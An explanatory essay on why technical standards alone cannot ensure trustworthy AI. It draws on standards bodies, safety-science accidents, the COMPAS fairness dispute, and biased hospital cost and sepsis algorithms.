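# Why technical standards alone cannot guarantee trustworthy AI

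## What AI standards do and what the socio-technical argument claims

A technical standard is a published document of agreed definitions, methods or requirements. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover how to describe, test and document AI systems, and how to run the organisations that build and use them. dig.watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* reports on a shared database of over 700 AI standards and technical reports. Governments and companies hope that standards will make AI trustworthy.

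The socio-technical argument holds that technical standards alone cannot guarantee trustworthy AI. A socio-technical system is the technology together with the people, organisations, rules and incentives that determine what it does in practice. On this view, much of the bias and harm that people attribute to AI comes from that larger system, so a product can fully meet a technical standard and still do harm.

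### Who writes standards, and why firms follow them

A standard is officially defined as a document based on consensus and approved by a recognised body, according to *standard* (2013), an entry in the online technical dictionary Electropedia. Three international bodies matter most for AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental network of 170 national standards bodies with more than 25,000 publications, according to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) covers electrical and electronic technology, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the United Nations agency for digital technologies. ISO and IEC run a joint committee for information technology, which sends its drafts to national bodies for a vote. Under the rules printed in ISO/IEC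 (1994), publication needs the approval of at least 75% of those voting. The engineers' association IEEE and the European bodies CEN and CENELEC also write AI standards. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes voluntary guidance. NIST describes the American system as led by the private sector, with the federal government as one participant among many.

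Most members of standards committees come from industry. *What will the role of standards be in AI governance?* (2023), an explainer from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, traces this to the kind of problem standards bodies have traditionally handled. When Blu-ray and HD DVD competed to become the format for video discs, for example, the companies had the knowledge and governments had little reason to step in.

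Firms have practical reasons to follow voluntary standards. The Ada Lovelace Institute points out that a court may treat a standard as evidence of reasonable conduct, so compliance offers some protection if a customer sues. Public buyers may refuse to deal with a supplier that does not comply. *AI governance and standards* (2025), a policy paper from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), adds that AI supply chains often involve parts from several companies in several countries, and a customer can write a requirement into its purchasing terms. Legislators can also attach a legal advantage to a standard, as the European Union does with its presumption of conformity. Even so, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes adoption of formal AI standards as the exception, because firms face a patchwork of unofficial industry frameworks that appear faster.

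### Four kinds of standard

*Standards at a glance*, from the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, sorts standards by purpose. Four kinds matter for the argument about trustworthy AI.

Terminology standards define words such as "bias" and "risk" so that a provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) and a deployer (the organisation that uses it in its own work) mean the same thing by them. Measurement standards specify how to measure a property but not what result is good enough. Threshold standards also set the required result, such as the accuracy a medical device must reach before regulators or hospitals treat it as safe. Management-system standards cover how an organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects mistakes. The best-known one for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, and a certificate for it covers an organisation's processes, not its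 product's performance.

People easily mistake compliance with a measurement standard for proof that the result is acceptable. A company that uses the recommended method to measure the gap in error rates between men and women has followed the standard whether the gap is one percentage point or thirty. Somebody still has to decide how large a gap is tolerable, and AI standards often set no limit. For example, the Ada Lovelace Institute describes a European project that set out to list characteristics of trustworthy AI, but only with "example metrics".

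### How a product gets its certificate

Child car seats show how the checking works. The American federal standard for them, which in this case is also law, runs to more than 18,000 words. As the Ada Lovelace Institute notes, it even specifies the temperature at which testers must wash the crash dummies' clothes (71 to 82 °C).

Conformity assessment means checking whether a product or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO's 2016 brochure *Conformity assessment for standards writers* says that the manufacturer, a purchaser or an independent body can do the checking, and that committees must word a standard so that any of them could apply it. A test method therefore has to specify how to prepare the samples, what equipment to use, what data to record and what the acceptance limits are, but leave open who runs the test. SRI's *Discerning Signal From Noise* (2023) defines certification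 as an independent body attesting that a product meets the requirements, typically by issuing a mark or label. Accreditation is a check on the bodies that do the assessing. ISO does not run certification schemes, so a company with an "ISO certificate" got it from another organisation.

A car seat is certified if its design performs within the limits when testers fasten it by the prescribed method with a prescribed dummy inside. The certificate does not cover a parent who threads the belt through the wrong slot. Most people accept this gap for car seats because engineers understand the relevant measurements and remedies well. The socio-technical argument disputes that the gap is as small for a system that scores job applicants or flags benefit claims.

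### The argument in steps

According to the socio-technical argument, a test examines a component under conditions assumed in advance, but whether the component does harm depends on how it interacts with people, organisations and incentives once it is in use. Passing the test therefore does not establish that the whole system is safe or fair.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, is the fullest recent statement. Its title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book about car design. AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another. The paper draws on safety science, the study of accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Engineers in those fields ask whether they built the system right (verification) and whether they built the right system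 (validation). Kroll and colleagues argue that both checks compare parts with a specification, and that neither generally captures how a complex system made of those parts will behave in real use.

On this account, safety is an emergent property, meaning it is simple to describe for the whole system but hard or impossible to describe part by part. A traffic jam is another example, since an inspector could examine every car in it and find nothing wrong.

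Kroll and colleagues' main example of an accident without a failed part is the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear disaster. The operators insisted to investigators that they had followed procedure, and by Kroll and colleagues' account, the investigation found no specific component failure. Engineers had been running the reactor in ways its designers had not intended, and had made small changes to the control rods without keeping adequate records. The example is imperfect, because the same paper describes a Soviet nuclear industry that rushed construction and ignored known design flaws, and many people would count a badly designed reactor as a faulty part. The case still shows that a plant can explode even when its parts behave as designed.

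The 2009 crash of Air France flight 447 bears more directly on certification. Ice briefly blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, but the autopilot did not malfunction by the standards of its certification process. The paper quotes the researcher Madeleine Elish, who attributes the crash mainly to the interaction between the automation and the pilots, for which no certification existed. With the autopilot officially in order, the crew took the blame. Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb blame for the rest of the system, as the front of a car absorbs the impact of a collision.

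In a third case, evidence from one aircraft was unreliable for another. Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem of its 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. But the subsystem in the new aircraft differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

All these cases start from accidents and work backwards, so they cannot show how often a system with well-tested parts does harm, and they leave out the systems that passed their tests and caused no trouble. A few sound counterexamples are enough to show that passing a test does not establish safety, but a hospital deciding how much weight to give a pass needs to know much more. Kroll and colleagues call the checking of components necessary but insufficient.

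### Five ways to leave out too much

Safety science explains why a tested component can be part of a dangerous system. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar argument about fairness. Computer scientists use abstraction to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore the rest. The paper argues that fairness is a property of social and legal systems such as employment or criminal justice, so looking for it in the tool alone is a category error. It describes five "traps" that follow.

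The framing trap is a failure to model the whole system over which fairness is supposed to hold. One example is a score that tells a judge how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. The developer may guarantee that, at given cut-offs, the tool's treatment of racial groups will differ by no more than some percentage. But judges follow the recommendation only some of the time. Suppose the tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups. If judges detain everyone it flags in one group but release half of those it flags in the other, the court detains 30 of every 100 defendants in the first group and 15 in the second, even though the tool still meets its guarantee.

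People fall into the portability trap when they move a solution from one social setting to another. Light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for a development project failed in West Africa because the engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator or how people metered and paid for electricity. Two court districts can also be different social settings, even when they use the same software for the same task.

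In the formalism trap, a formula replaces a concept that is partly procedural and open to dispute. American employment regulators use an 80% guideline to compare how often a hiring test selects people from different groups. Some computer scientists turned this into a mathematical definition of discrimination. In law, this comparison is only the first step. The employer may then show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business, and the applicant may respond that an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative existed. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, supports this point by observing that a classification system presupposes complete coverage of what it describes, which social settings never allow.

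A new tool also changes the behaviour and values of the people around it, and designers who overlook this fall into the ripple effect trap. For example, lawyers recognise at least seven purposes of punishment, including rehabilitation and deterrence. A dangerousness score is relevant to only one, keeping dangerous people locked up, and judges who see the score every day may come to give that purpose more weight than the others.

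Finally, the solutionism trap is the failure to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. If defendants miss hearings mainly because they are poor, building a more accurate predictor of missed hearings may be the wrong response.

These arguments are conceptual, with illustrations rather than measurements. The framing and ripple effect traps in particular involve predictions about what judges and other users do with a score, and measuring the size of those effects requires studies of real use.

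### Three claims that need separating

Writers on this subject often run together three different claims, which call for different remedies.

The most modest claim is that technical tests are insufficient. It follows from the reasoning about components and wholes, and it allows for better tests, including tests of the tool together with its users.

A stronger claim is that a standard cannot settle some questions, however good the tests become. As Selbst and colleagues argue, mathematics cannot determine which of several conflicting definitions of fairness to use, because the choice depends on which mistakes matter more. When a résumé-screening program wrongly rejects someone, that person loses the chance at the job, whereas wrongly letting someone through means the employer conducts an unnecessary interview. In criminal justice, the mistake to worry about may be the false alarm that keeps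 a person in jail. Communities also change their minds about fairness, and writing one definition into code means taking a side. In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) go further, arguing that trustworthiness is a relationship between people, not a property that a system acquires by meeting standards. On their view, people with experience of surveillance or discrimination may reasonably distrust a system that complies with every rule. This seems to conflate being trusted with being trustworthy. Whether people trust a bridge is separate from whether it will bear their weight, and a standard can help with the latter. The narrower point about fairness does not depend on this account of trustworthiness.

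The third claim is that standards bodies may be the wrong authority to settle a question, even where a document could settle it. The Ada Lovelace Institute gives the example of a requirement that a dataset be "representative", which might be a mathematical property, a legal issue or a moral question. It doubts that industry-led committees have the incentives, understanding or legitimacy to decide. Joining costs money, drafts are not usually public, and a finished standard can cost hundreds of pounds to read. ITU acknowledges that civil-society groups, small firms and many delegations from poorer countries lack the time and funds to take part, and that the staff of large technology companies have disproportionate influence. Global Network Initiative's *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* complains of one result, that AI standards often address only a limited set of human rights or replace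 them with words like "ethics" and "trust".

The claim that standards are insufficient and the claim that committees lack the authority to set them can each be true without the other. Crash tests for car seats are insufficient because parents misuse the seats, yet hardly anyone disputes an engineering committee's authority to set the crash limits. A committee of vendors, on the other hand, might devise a flawless test for a definition of fairness that it had no right to choose. More testing helps only with insufficiency, while opening the committees to other groups or leaving the decision to a legislature helps only with authority.

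### The main objection

People who write standards have a good answer to much of this. No standard ever promised a guarantee, and Guide 51 (ISO/IEC, 1990), which advises on writing safety into standards, states that "there can be no absolute safety". If the socio-technical argument is only that standards don't guarantee good outcomes, it is an argument against a position nobody holds. If it is meant to add a requirement, no one could check whether that requirement had been met. ISO tells committees to write requirements that are clear and precise enough for everyone to interpret them alike, with limiting values where these are pertinent. "Consider the whole of society" meets none of these criteria, so two auditors would reach different verdicts and a provider would never know when it had finished.

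Standards documents don't claim to guarantee trustworthy AI, but some people use them as if they did. A buyer sees the certificate, not the caveat in a guide for committee members. Kroll and colleagues describe AI developers who treat benchmark results as safety, and organisations that rely on a model's certification instead of governing the system around it. Standards bodies encourage this to some degree. In the Seoul Statement of December 2025, reproduced in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026), ISO, IEC and ITU declare that international standards, "reinforced through conformity assessment, build trust". They also commit to including "socio-technical dimensions" in their work and accept that the impact of AI depends on its context. Standards bodies and proponents of the socio-technical argument now nearly agree that technical standards alone are insufficient.

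The critics want to test a bounded system, not the whole of society. Selbst and colleagues concede that a model of everything would be useless, and advise drawing the boundary around at least one technical element and one social one. Researchers can, for example, study a risk score together with the judges who read it. de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, likewise treat abstraction as unavoidable. The mistake is to leave out something that matters, whether in the algorithm, in daily operations, in the organisation or in the institutions and laws around it. Product safety has worked this way for decades. In the next edition of Guide 51, ISO/IEC (1999) had standards writers consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, which includes the parent who puts the belt in the wrong slot, and ISO/IEC (2014) added provisions on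 vulnerable consumers.

Kroll and colleagues favour doing this with STAMP, one of the systematic methods that safety engineers use. Analysts first define the losses they want to prevent. They then map who or what controls each part of the system, including managers and regulators, and what feedback each controller receives. They use the map to search for paths to hazardous states, then redesign the system to remove those states or add controls to recover from them. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how well STAMP works for AI systems, which learn from examples instead of following a written procedure. They also warn that people may assume a system is safe because it passed a STAMP analysis, which would repeat the original mistake on a larger scale.

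The reply answers the charge that the socio-technical argument is untestable, but every wider boundary still leaves something outside, and there is no general rule for where to stop. A wider test also doesn't settle which definition of fairness to use or who may choose it. How much these limits matter depends on what a particular test left out and whether the harm came from that omission. A case can also count against the argument. If the fault lay in the model and an ordinary test would have caught it, the remedy is a better standard. Four questions help distinguish these cases.

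1. Where did the harm enter?
2. What could a technical standard have tested?
3. What would it have missed?
4. What helped?

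## COMPAS: why a standard cannot settle which fairness measure to use

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 *Machine Bias*, an investigation by the non-profit news organisation ProPublica, concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool treated black and white defendants alike. Both sides had figures to support them, but they disagreed about what a fair tool should equalise, and more testing could not resolve that disagreement.

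### What the two sides measured

Northpointe calculated its scores from the answers to 137 questions, which came from defendants and their criminal records. It did not publish the calculation. It labelled scores of 1 to 4 low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County in Florida used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. They kept the people scored before trial and searched court and jail records for new arrests. They had enough information on 7,214 of these people to compare the score with what happened over two years. They counted any medium or high score as a prediction that the person would reoffend, referred to here as a flag.

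Four quantities describe the results:

- The base rate (p) is the share of a group that reoffends.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool flags anyway.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the tool fails to flag.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who do reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
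|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates. Among people with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. Among people whom police arrested again, it had given white defendants a low-risk score more often. Northpointe emphasised predictive value, because flagged defendants were about equally likely to reoffend whatever their race.

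In its answer to Northpointe, ProPublica explained the disagreement as a difference in perspective. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how often such scores are right, which predictive value measures. A defendant who will not reoffend cares about the chance of getting a high score anyway, which is the false positive rate.

Some critics also objected that ProPublica's analysis set the bar too low by counting medium scores as flags. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, the tool was three times as likely to flag a black defendant wrongly as a white one. Differences in age and criminal record explain some of the gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calculated that among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex,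 prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a more serious problem, a data-processing mistake that left too many reoffenders in the dataset. The mistake raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, so the base rates in the table are too high and the predictive values are unreliable. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

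### Why both sides could not get what they wanted

Chouldechova proved with a simple counting argument that the two demands conflict whenever base rates differ, unless the tool raises no false alarms.

Take a group of N people, of whom pN reoffend. The tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. It also wrongly flags (1 − p)N × FPR people who do not reoffend. Since PPV is the correct share of all flags, the ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is (1 − PPV)/PPV. Therefore:

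(1 − p) × FPR / [p × (1 − FNR)] = (1 − PPV)/PPV

Rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

If two groups have the same predictive value and false negative rate, the last two factors are the same for both. The first factor, p/(1 − p), is larger for the group with the higher base rate, so its false positive rate must also be larger.

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 300 of them. Because 60% of its flags are correct, it also flags 200 (40%) of the 500 people who do not reoffend. In the second group the base rate is 30%, so the tool flags 180 of the 300 people who reoffend and 120 (17%) of the 700 who do not.

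A developer could equalise the false positive rates, but another measure of the tool's performance would get worse. Flagging fewer people in the first group could lower its rate to 17%, but if the predictive value stayed at 0.6, the tool would miss 74% of that group's reoffenders instead of 40%. Flagging more people in the second group until its rate reached 40% would produce 280 wrong flags alongside the 180 correct ones, so only 39% of flags in that group would be right, compared with 60% in the first. A judge would then need to know a defendant's group to interpret a flag.

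The trade-off would have been similar in Broward County. Chouldechova calculated that giving black defendants the same false positive rate as white defendants, while keeping predictive value equal, would have meant missing about 70% of black reoffenders, compared with the 28% that COMPAS actually missed. At the same time, Kleinberg and colleagues showed that a similar conflict arises for the scores themselves, before anyone chooses a cut-off.

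A more accurate tool would wrongly flag far fewer people, which is a good reason to want one, but it would not change the ratio between the two groups' false positive rates. A tool with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both groups would wrongly flag 100 of the 500 non-reoffenders in the first group (20%) and 60 of the 700 in the second (9%). A non-reoffender in the first group would still be 2.3 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in the second. When PPV and FNR are equal across groups, that ratio depends only on the base rates. If the base rates differ, the disparity disappears only when the tool makes no false alarms, and no one has such a tool for predicting crime.

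The identity also applies to a judge who decides without a score, because the judge is still making predictions, with false positive and false negative rates for each group. Abandoning COMPAS would therefore not have avoided the conflict, and it would have made the errors harder to count. Chouldechova also notes a large body of research in which statistical tools tend to be more accurate than professionals' own judgement.

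### What an ordinary test would have caught

COMPAS also had a problem with accuracy, separate from the dispute over how to define fairness. ProPublica found that the tool correctly ranked the risk of two randomly chosen defendants 63.6% of the time. Northpointe had reported 68% in its own study, where it cited a rule of thumb that 70% or more is satisfactory. On either figure, the tool would have failed a standard that required 70%.

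COMPAS also failed Northpointe's preferred test in a comparison of men and women. Among the people it rated high risk, 61.2% of the men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of the women. A judge who relied on the label alone would have overestimated the danger from women. A routine check by the deployer, Broward County, would have revealed the problem. Northpointe already sold a remedy, a separate version for women, but the county did not use it.

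Such checks were rare. In a 2013 review of 19 American risk tools, cited by ProPublica, the researchers Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh found that only one or two American studies had examined whether most of the tools worked, and the tools' own developers had often run those studies. Desmarais could find no substantial set of studies on racial bias. A measurement standard requiring independent results for each group would have filled much of that gap years earlier.

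Florida's open-records laws helped outsiders examine COMPAS. They were one reason ProPublica chose Broward County. Because ProPublica published its data, other people could check its work without agreeing on which fairness measure was right. Chouldechova used the same records for her empirical results, and the 2019 reanalysis found the processing mistake in them.

### What arrest records leave out

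All the figures so far depend on how reoffending is defined. ProPublica defined it as a new arrest within two years, following Northpointe's guide, which says the score is meant to predict a new misdemeanour or felony in that period. The reporters excluded traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date, but the definition still covered offences as minor as driving with an expired licence.

Arrest records reflect what the police did as well as what the defendant did. Many crimes never lead to an arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics for 2015 in which police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some people recorded as not reoffending had probably reoffended without getting caught. If the chance of getting caught differs between groups, a fairness test based on arrests can mislead.

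Suppose 400 people reoffend in each of two groups of 1,000. Police patrol one group's neighbourhood more heavily and arrest 300 of the reoffenders there, but only 200 in the other. The records now show base rates of 30% and 20%, even though both groups reoffended at the same rate. A tool that predicted these arrests perfectly would have no false positives or false negatives, so it would pass every test that ProPublica and Northpointe argued about. It would still flag 50% more people in the heavily policed group.

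No fairness metric computed from arrest records alone could detect this, because an offender who was never arrested looks the same in those records as an innocent person. Investigators would need other evidence, such as surveys asking people about crimes they had suffered or committed. The COMPAS data cannot show how much, if any, of the difference in Broward County's base rates came from policing.

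### What the bias standards ask for

Three documents published since the dispute address this subject. The most demanding is ISO/IEC TS 12791, *Treatment of unwanted bias in classification and regression machine learning tasks* (2024), a technical specification that the European bodies CEN and CENELEC have also adopted.

The final ISO/IEC draft, which national bodies voted on in the summer of 2024, requires an organisation to set its acceptance criteria before it evaluates the system. The criteria must be testable, and numerical where they concern the system's outputs. The organisation must justify them in writing and record why it chose its metrics. If accuracy differs between groups, it must tell the relevant stakeholders and explain the difference. The draft mentions a maximum false positive or false negative rate as one possible criterion, but does not specify a value.

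Northpointe could have met these requirements by choosing equal predictive value and explaining that judges need scores with a consistent meaning, while a competitor could have met them by choosing equal false positive rates and explaining that people who would not reoffend should face an equal risk of being labelled high-risk. Both companies would have complied, even though their tools would have treated the same defendants differently.

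The draft tries to involve other people in the decision. The organisation must declare which stakeholders took part, and those stakeholders must indicate whether they are satisfied with how the system operates. But the clause sets out no consequence if they are dissatisfied. A public defender could object to a tool's false positive rate, and the developer could record the objection and carry on.

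ISO/IEC refer readers to an earlier technical report, TR 24027 from 2021, for the metrics themselves. It remains in use, and Singapore Standards eShop's *TR ISO/IEC TR 24027:2026* (2026) lists an unchanged national adoption. The report's metrics include equal false positive rates, equal error rates of both kinds, and equal shares of each group receiving a given result. The organisation chooses among them and decides how large a gap to allow. The report has no separate entry for equal predictive value, the measure Northpointe relied on.

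The third document, IEEE 7003-2024, concentrates on process. According to IEEE (2024), it includes criteria for choosing the data used to check for bias, guidelines for stating where an algorithm is fit for use, and suggestions for preventing users from misreading the algorithm's results. The IEEE working group says the standard centres on a "Bias Profile" and separates bias that usefully guides a prediction from bias that adds to inequality. Neither description mentions a numerical limit on differences between groups.

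Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, complain that TS 12791 and a related European document avoid the disputed question of what bias is. That seems accurate, but it is hard to see what else a general document could do. TS 12791 covers any system that sorts cases into categories or predicts a number, from loan applications to medical scans, so a single fairness metric would be wrong for many of them. The written justification is also useful, because it lets outsiders dispute a choice that a developer might otherwise have made without noticing.

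The ISO/IEC documents require organisations to consider, where relevant to the use, how labels that stand in for something unobservable can have unintended effects. A developer who took this seriously would have to discuss how arrests differ from the crimes they stand in for. But the developer could not learn from the requirement how large that difference is, or whether the tool should go ahead if nobody knows.

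### Could a court or regulator choose instead?

Defenders of standards can reply that the theorem rules out only exact equality, which nobody demands from a real product. A standard might allow predictive values to differ by a few percentage points and require error rates to be reasonably close.

Chouldechova partly supports this. She shows that allowing even a slight difference in predictive values makes a wide range of error rates possible. By a rough calculation from ProPublica's figures, black defendants would have had exactly the same false positive and false negative rates as white defendants if their predictive value had been about 70%, against 59% for white defendants. A tolerance of 11 points would therefore have been enough, in theory, to equalize the error rates. In the invented example, where the base rates are further apart, the tolerance would have to be 18 points.

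Reaching those figures in practice is harder, and might require a different cut-off for each race, so that two defendants with the same score received different recommendations. Tolerances make the conflict less severe, but somebody would still have to decide whether 11 points is an acceptable gap and whether the gap should be in predictive value rather than another measure.

The stronger half of the reply is that a court or regulator can choose a fairness metric for one use without defining fairness for every purpose, because the consequences of each mistake in that use are known.

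Chouldechova illustrates this with a simple sentencing rule under which flagged defendants get the maximum penalty and everyone else gets the minimum. Among people who will not reoffend, the difference in average penalty between two groups equals the difference in their false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If flagged defendants got twelve months in jail and everyone else got none, then at Broward County's false positive rates, black non-reoffenders would get about 2.6 months more on average than white ones. For detention, there is a good case for prioritizing the false positive rate.

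When a high risk score brings help, the more worrying mistake is giving a low score to someone who needed support. The federal courts' own risk tool, for example, is meant to guide efforts to reduce reoffending, so a high score can be a benefit. A hiring regulator might care more about the share of each group that is selected, which the American 80% guideline compares. These judgements are open to argument, but they are no harder than many that courts and regulators already make.

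American courts and voters have made some decisions about these tools without choosing a fairness metric. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the scores came with written warnings, including one that studies had raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rated minority offenders as high risk. The court left judges to work out what that warning meant for each defendant. In 2020, California voted on whether to adopt a system based on risk assessments at all, and rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with one.

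So the reply succeeds against anyone who thinks the theorem makes fair prediction impossible. It does not show that a technical standard is enough, because a body with authority over the particular use must still choose the fairness measure. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, go further and argue that standards cannot certify respect for fundamental rights, because whether a right has been violated depends on context and needs a judge to decide. On the more modest view, a standard becomes much more useful once a court or regulator has chosen the measure. It can specify how to calculate the chosen rate, how many cases a test needs and how long to follow each defendant. Before it could do so, the court would have to decide whether an arrest for driving with an expired licence should count as reoffending.

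## Two hospital algorithms: a wrong target and a changed setting

In 2019, researchers examined a widely used hospital algorithm that predicted what a patient's care would cost. Hospitals used the prediction as a guide to how much help the patient needed. Cost was a proxy target, meaning a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the thing people care about. The researchers had records of both cost and illness, so they could compare the two, whereas nobody could check Broward County's arrest records against the crimes people had actually committed.

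An algorithm with the wrong target has that fault at every hospital that installs it. Other faults depend on the hospital. The results of a common sepsis alert, for example, can vary widely between sites.

### Predicting cost in place of illness

American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use software to select candidates. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these tools, using records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at an academic hospital, all of whom had insurance.

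The algorithm used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical spending in the next. Its inputs included diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them.

Caring for sicker people generally costs more, but the relationship differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than care for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Even insured patients may lack transport or childcare, especially if they are poor. Patients' trust in doctors and the way doctors treat Black patients may also contribute. In one trial, Black patients randomly assigned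 to a Black doctor took up more of the preventive care they were offered.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that each chronic illness adds $3,000 to a White patient's yearly costs, and that a Black patient with the same illnesses costs $1,800 less in total. A White patient with 4 illnesses and a Black patient with 4.6 would then both have a predicted cost of $12,000 and receive the same rank. Better predictions would not close this gap, because the actual costs differ in the same way. In the paper's words, "accurate prediction of costs necessarily means being racially biased on health".

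The real gap was larger. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney failure than White patients with the same score. These differences in blood pressure and severity appeared in measurements and laboratory results, so differences in which diagnoses doctors recorded cannot fully explain the gap.

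Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without the gap. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could have matched that figure in practice, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

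### The accuracy test it would have passed

An ordinary check would have shown that Black and White patients with the same score went on to have nearly the same costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. By this measure, the algorithm was fair. Northpointe had claimed a similar kind of equality for COMPAS.

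The Society of Actuaries had done such a check. It evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Kroll and colleagues describe the developers as explicitly concerned about bias but unable to see that their choice of proxy was hiding it. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, which examines how health researchers choose what to predict, concludes that the model would have passed a conventional validity check, since cost is a reliable and well-measured quantity.

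Total cost was a questionable target even for a hospital interested only in its budget, because care management saves money mainly by preventing emergencies and increases spending on things like primary care. The choice was still understandable, since the programmes exist partly to save money, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies had built similar tools.

### What changing the target did

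To isolate the effect of the target, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same hospital's data. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile.

| What the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
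| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models are defensible, yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the third. The illness model would have ranked last if the models had been judged on how accurately they predicted total cost, so an accuracy standard built on the wrong target could have excluded the better product.

Doctors corrected little of the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores.

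The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses in total than White patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the inputs and the training method but changed the target to an index combining predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

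A count of illnesses is also an imperfect measure, since a patient who cannot get to a clinic may never be diagnosed. Records of uneven quality can make a model inaccurate even when its target is sound. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a setting where the quality of family-history reports differed by race, and a risk algorithm that ignored race underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race as an input made the predictions more accurate and moved more Black participants into the high-risk group. Leaving race out, as the cost algorithm did, therefore does not guarantee that an algorithm is fair.

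### Epic's figures and Michigan's

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better if treatment starts early. Epic Systems, which supplies software to 56% of American hospitals and health systems, released a sepsis model in 2018. It recalculated each patient's risk score about every 15 minutes, and a high score could trigger an alert to staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

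Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) found an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the hospital's alert setting, which was within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 843 of the flagged stays (12%) involved sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one case.

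Doctors had already treated most of those 843 promptly. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients flagged. But doctors may have caught cases the alert missed, and the study did not establish that the model had harmed anyone.

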